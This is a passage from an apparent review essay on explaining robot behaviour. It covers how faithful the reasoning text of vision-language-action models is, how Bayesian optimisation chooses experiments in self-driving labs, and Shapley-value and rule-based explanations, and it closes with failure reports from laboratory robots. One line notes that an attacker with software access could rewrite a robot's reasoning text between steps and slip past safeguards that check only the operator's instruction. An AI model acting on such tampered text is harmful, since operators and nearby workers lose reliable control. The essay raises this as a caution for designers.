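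Recent studies differ in how they decide what a feature stands for. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) starts from quantities chosen in advance, so researchers can compare each reading with a known true value. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) instead scores features against events in recordings of the robot, and warns against assuming that features will separate into clean concepts. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for features linked to success or failure in 500 runs. A feature that activates before failures could serve as an alarm even if it doesn't show what caused them.

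*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) comes closer to addressing what the motion depends on. It traces where two models process changes in an instruction's wording by using activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run into another and see whether the output changes. The same technique could in principle show whether a reasoning text reaches the part of the network that produces the motion. The paper also cites a study of five models, which found that averaging the internal values across tokens destroys information needed for the action, even when the averaged values seem to be reconstructed well. A compact readout can therefore look accurate but omit information needed to move the arm.

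Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) also tried such interventions on real hardware in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They changed the behaviour of a UR5 cobot arm by adjusting a model's internal values without retraining it.

For the conveyor, internal features would be most useful as separate evidence to compare with the reasoning text. If the text reads "holding the part" while the feature for a closed gripper is inactive, an engineer has a reason to distrust one of them. Features aren't conclusive on their own, and an operator can't read them. Even a well-supported feature name can mislead, as with Ahmed and colleagues' reversed arm movements.

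### What carries over to a factory or laboratory

The evidence on reasoning text comes from simulated arms doing household tasks and from recorded or simulated traffic. None of these experiments measured how often such text would be correct on a production line or at a laboratory bench, or how workers would use it. Häon and colleagues used a suitable type of arm for these settings, a UR5, but they tested control of the robot, not explanations for the people next to it.

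In Trinh and colleagues' comparison of tasks, wrong words did the most harm where one scene allowed many goals, and little where the scene already determined the job. A cobot cell that handles the same part all day resembles the second case, so its motions may hardly depend on the text. The text would then be a poor explanation, however accurate it sounded. The text may matter more on a laboratory bench where the same vials and instruments serve dozens of procedures. These are cautious guesses that need testing on the particular model, since GraspVLA and DeepThinkVLA already behave so differently.

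Until such a test exists for a robot, it is safer to treat its text as a record of what the network wrote than as the reason for what the arm did. A screen could show "Stated plan: reject, scratch on left edge" next to the photograph, so that the worker can at least check the description. The log should also contain the random seed. Without it, an investigator who reruns the model may get a different text for the same scene, as happened in most of Mayumu and colleagues' clips.

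Reasoning text that does control the robot's motion also needs protection. Trinh and colleagues warn that someone with access to the software could rewrite the text between steps 3 and 4, and that safeguards that check only the operator's instruction would not detect the change.

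## What must a laboratory robot explain, and how can it?

People usually decide in advance what a factory cobot will make, but in an automated laboratory, software may also decide which experiments to run. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes self-driving laboratories as systems that select experiments with machine learning and then carry them out with automation.

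A scientist needs to know both why the software chose a recipe and how the robot carried it out. Suppose the reaction in one vial gives a yield of 45%. The software's reason for choosing that recipe helps the scientist judge whether the yield is disappointing. The scientist also needs to know how the robot filled the vial, to tell whether 45% is actually the yield of that recipe.

### How the software chooses an experiment

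According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the most widely used method for choosing experiments in self-driving laboratories is Bayesian optimisation. It suits searches where experiments are too slow or expensive to try every combination.

The method has two parts, which *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict the outcome of each possible experiment and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function then turns these predictions into a score. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score, adds the result to its data and repeats the process. (Researchers call the statistical model a surrogate model, but it stands in for the unknown chemistry, not for a robot's policy. "Prediction model" avoids the confusion.)

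A simple acquisition function is:

score = expected yield + 2 × uncertainty

Suppose the software has three candidates (the numbers are invented):

| Experiment | Expected yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The robot runs B. The explanation "B promised the best yield" is false, because A had the highest predicted yield. If the prediction errors are independent and follow a bell curve, B has about a 31% chance of yielding more than A.

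The explanation "B was the most informative bet" is close to the rule, but "informative" alone would fit C better because C's result is the least certain. A rule designed only to improve the prediction model could well choose C. The score is in effect an optimistic estimate of the yield, so the most accurate short explanation is probably "B could plausibly turn out better than the others."

The difference affects how a scientist interprets the result. If B yields 45%, the result is within the stated uncertainty of 0.20, and the laboratory now knows much more about B. But a scientist who read that B was expected to give the best yield may conclude that the prediction model is poor.

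A full explanation would also mention the factor of 2, which a person chose. With any factor below two-thirds, the robot would have run A, and with any factor above five, it would have run C. Anyone can check these counterfactuals with a calculator, which is rarely possible when a neural network makes the choice.

Real acquisition functions can have more terms. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a general formula that also subtracts the cost and risk of each experiment. If B required an hour of cleaning and the laboratory deducted 0.25 for that, B's score would fall to 0.75 and the robot would run A. An explanation that left out the cleaning would make the choice look like a mistake.

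The laboratory has to save the predictions from before the experiment. Once the robot has run B, the prediction model's uncertainty about it is much lower, so a score recalculated the next day could no longer show why the robot chose B.

### A chemical reason written afterwards

A chemist may find these scores unsatisfying and ask for a chemical reason. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) notes that interpreting the decisions of Bayesian optimisation typically takes programming and statistical expertise that many scientists lack. A language model could easily supply a chemical reason, such as "B uses a more polar solvent, which should stabilise the intermediate."

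If the prediction model received only temperatures, amounts and a code number for each solvent, its score used no information about polarity or intermediates. The sentence would then be plausible, and might be good chemistry, but it would not be a faithful account of how the model computed the score.

This kind of error can lead to mistaken scientific conclusions. If B yields 75%, the chemist may take this as support for the idea about the intermediate, as though the laboratory had set out to test it. A simple check is to tell the language model that the software chose A and ask for the reason again. If it writes an equally convincing chemical argument for A, the laboratory should treat both arguments as suggestions for further experiments.

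Language models can also choose experiments. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* describes Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 searches the internet and technical documentation, runs code, and plans and carries out chemistry experiments. *La Agente Óptima* cites a project that connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory for six rounds of protein-synthesis experiments. In such systems, the model's stated rationale may influence which experiment it chooses, but there may be no explicit score to compare the rationale with. To test for that influence, researchers would have to alter the rationale and see whether the choice changes, as they have done with the reasoning text of robot arms.

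### Dividing the score among the settings

*Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration* (Rodemann, Croppi et al., 2024) explains a proposal by calculating how much each setting contributed to the proposal's score. It uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A player's share is the average amount the player adds, over every order in which the team could have formed.

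Suppose B differs from an average candidate in its temperature and its amount of catalyst. The prediction model gives these values (again invented):

| Settings taken from B | Expected yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average candidate) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Temperature only | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Catalyst only | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

B's temperature adds 0.08 to the expected yield if it changes first, and 0.10 if it changes after the catalyst. Its share is therefore 0.09. The same calculation for the other values divides up the whole difference of 0.30 between B and the average candidate:

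| Setting | Through expected yield | Through 2 × uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Catalyst | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The software could now report that it proposed this temperature mainly because the predicted yield there is good, and this amount of catalyst mainly because its effect is uncertain. The two reasons can be separated because the score is a sum, and an input's Shapley value for a sum equals the sum of its Shapley values for the parts.

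The shares always add up correctly, but they explain only why B scored higher than an average candidate, so a chemist who asks "Why B and not A?" also needs the shares for A.

Rodemann and colleagues checked their method on mathematical functions whose important settings they already knew. With four settings of increasing importance, the Shapley values increased in the same order. In another test, one of two settings caused nearly all the random variation in the results, and the method correctly attributed the avoidance of that variation to that setting. A laboratory could use the distinction between random variation and uncertainty from too little data, because more experiments reduce that uncertainty but won't make an erratic dispenser consistent.

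The researchers then simulated people adjusting an exosuit, a soft wearable device that supports the back during lifting. They built the simulation from the recorded preferences of 15 people, with a second optimisation program acting as the user. This simulated user replaced the optimiser's proposal if the balance between the Shapley values of the proposal's two settings differed too much from the expected balance. Together, the simulated user and the optimiser did better than either did alone, and better than two other kinds of team, for all 15 people, and significantly better for 10.

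The simulated user began with 90 data points and the optimiser with three. When the researchers drastically reduced the user's knowledge, every team did worse than the optimiser alone. Explanations that invite people to overrule a proposal may therefore help an experienced chemist but hinder staff who know little about the reaction. Real users, unlike the simulated one, may also misread Shapley values.

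### Rules for the finished search

A scientist who arrives after the last experiment may care less about B than about which settings work. In *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*, Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2024) extract if-then rules for this purpose. A rule for the reaction might read, "If the temperature is 70 to 80 °C and the catalyst is 4% to 6%, the yield should be 75% to 85%."

The software derives such rules from the prediction model because the experiments themselves are few and concentrated around the best results. It samples evenly from the whole range of settings and uses the model to predict the result and uncertainty for each sample. It then groups similar samples, but keeps groups apart if merging them would mix very different predictions. The lowest and highest settings in a group become the "if" part of a rule, and the range of predicted results becomes the "then" part.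 Finally, the software ranks the rules and discards the least useful. It can also show an engineer which settings to leave alone and which to adjust, and within what range.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of sampled points for which the prediction fell within the range given by the rule. Fidelity was between 0.98 and 1.00 on five mathematical test functions, with at most six rules for each, and between 0.81 and 1.00 for tuning neural networks.

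A vague rule can score well on this measure, since "the yield should be 10% to 90%" would cover nearly every prediction. In the network-tuning tests, fidelity also measures only agreement with the prediction model, which may be wrong about the real system. The evaluation did not cover chemistry or involve users.

Another option is to keep the proposals simple enough to need less explanation. Some earlier methods search only settings that people can interpret, but this may exclude the best recipe. *BONSAI* (2026) also aims for simplicity and interpretability in Bayesian optimisation.

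### What people do with these explanations

The closest evidence from scientists comes from *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2023), in which four battery researchers helped an optimiser find the electrolyte mixture that conducts ions best. In each round, the software offered the mixture with the highest ordinary score and a second one that it selected using the researcher's earlier choices as well.

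With the explanations switched on, researchers saw maps of the predicted results and uncertainties, along with Shapley values for both mixtures. After each experiment, they also learned the probability that they had picked the better mixture. They chose more accurately with these features than without, and the search reached good mixtures sooner. This held for a well-known family of electrolytes and for one that none of them had worked with.

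In one example, the mixture with the lower ordinary score made more chemical sense. Its Shapley values gave more weight to the lithium salt, which chemists regard as the key ingredient for conductivity. This could give a researcher a good reason to overrule the score.

The result is promising, but the study had only four participants. Adachi and colleagues also tested the features together, so the feedback after each choice may have helped more than the Shapley values. One participant initially relied heavily on the software's suggestions, while another kept trusting their own preferences even as the prediction model improved. To limit the damage from poor choices, the software reduces the influence of people's preferences as data accumulate. The researchers also noticed that participants tended to expect an "oracle" that understood the whole chemical process, which a prediction model fitted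 to a few dozen results cannot be.

In a much larger study, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) asked 213 online participants to correct an optimiser's imperfect settings for a virtual egg cooker until the egg was soft-boiled. Each person had five attempts per egg. They cooked three eggs without an explanation and then three with a bar chart, a rule or a sentence that showed which settings to adjust and within what range. The success rate rose from 29% to 54%, and the format made no significant difference.

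The eggs without explanations always came first, so some of the gain may be due to practice. The explanations also told people what to do, so the study can't show whether understanding the optimiser helped. Ratings of understanding rose, but the researchers acknowledge that success may have made people feel they understood more. They found no evidence of over-reliance, but they had designed all the explanations to be truthful, so participants had little opportunity to follow a bad one.

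No one appears to have published a user study of explanations in a working automated laboratory. Chakraborty and colleagues reported in 2025 that only one of the methods they reviewed for explaining Bayesian optimisation, by Adachi and colleagues, had been tested with people. Battery researchers choosing between recipes resemble laboratory staff much more than people cooking virtual eggs do, but neither group had to judge whether a robot had prepared a sample correctly.

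### When the robot spoils a sample

A handling error can make a faithful explanation misleading. Suppose the robot spills part of B's catalyst, and the vial yields 20% when a correct one would have yielded 85%. If the software assumes a measurement error of 0.05, its expected yield for B falls from 0.60 to about 0.22, and B's score falls from 1.00 to about 0.32. The robot is unlikely to try B again. A scientist who asks why will be told that B gave a poor yield. This is what the software based its choice on, but it is wrong about the chemistry because the spill caused the low yield.

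Conventional Bayesian optimisation is vulnerable to this because it uses only the final measurement, as Torresi and Friederich (2025) point out in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*. Their extension also uses measurements taken partway through an experiment to decide what to do next. They designed it to make the search more efficient, but intermediate measurements could also reveal handling errors. Before the reaction began, for example, a scale under the vial would show that some of the catalyst was missing.

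If the laboratory only discards the spoiled result, B keeps its score of 1.00 and the robot runs it again. That is sensible if the spill was an accident. But if B's mixture is too thick for the pipette, the robot will fail again and the software will keep proposing B. The laboratory therefore needs to know whether the equipment or the recipe caused the failure.

### What an error report should tell the scientist

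Some laboratory robots already communicate with chemists about their work. *ORGANA* (2024) presents a robotic assistant that turns chemists' instructions into goals for the robot. It can carry out solubility screening, recrystallisation, pH experiments and electrochemical measurements. After a failure, a chemist also needs an explanation that traces the robot's actions back to the goal of the experiment.

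*LabRobFail* (2026) addresses such failures with a benchmark for chemistry robots and a specialised vision-language model. The model has to identify the task, detect a failure, determine when it happened, judge its severity, classify it and suggest a correction.

The baseline results suggest that general-purpose models find this difficult, even in laboratory environments they have seen before. These are the scores of four fairly small models:

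| Model | Detects a failure | Finds when it happened | Classifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.5% | 5.6% | 35.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 53.0% | 13.2% | 31.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 47.0% | 12.4% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 47.5% | 13.8% | 33.2% |

If half the test recordings contain a failure, guessing would get about 50% of the detections right. Larger or newer models may do much better, but a laboratory that just connected one of these four to a camera could not rely on its reports, especially about when a failure happened. The laboratory needs that time to tell which vials the robot handled before the fault and which it handled after.

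The benchmark grades each suggested correction by how closely its wording matches a reference answer, so "add 50 millilitres" could score well even when the right answer is "add 5 millilitres". A laboratory would need to check amounts, units and the names of substances separately.

A correct diagnosis of the robot's failure may still omit what the scientist most needs to know. "The gripper tilted the vial at 14:32" helps an engineer repair the gripper, but the scientist also needs to know which sample was in the vial, how much was lost, and whether the optimiser has already used the result. A useful report would read, "Vial B received 3.1 g of catalyst solution instead of 5.0 g. Its yield is marked invalid, and the optimiser has not used it." If the optimiser had used the result, the report should also list the experiments it chose afterwards, because they may have been the wrong experiments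 even if the robot handled their samples perfectly.
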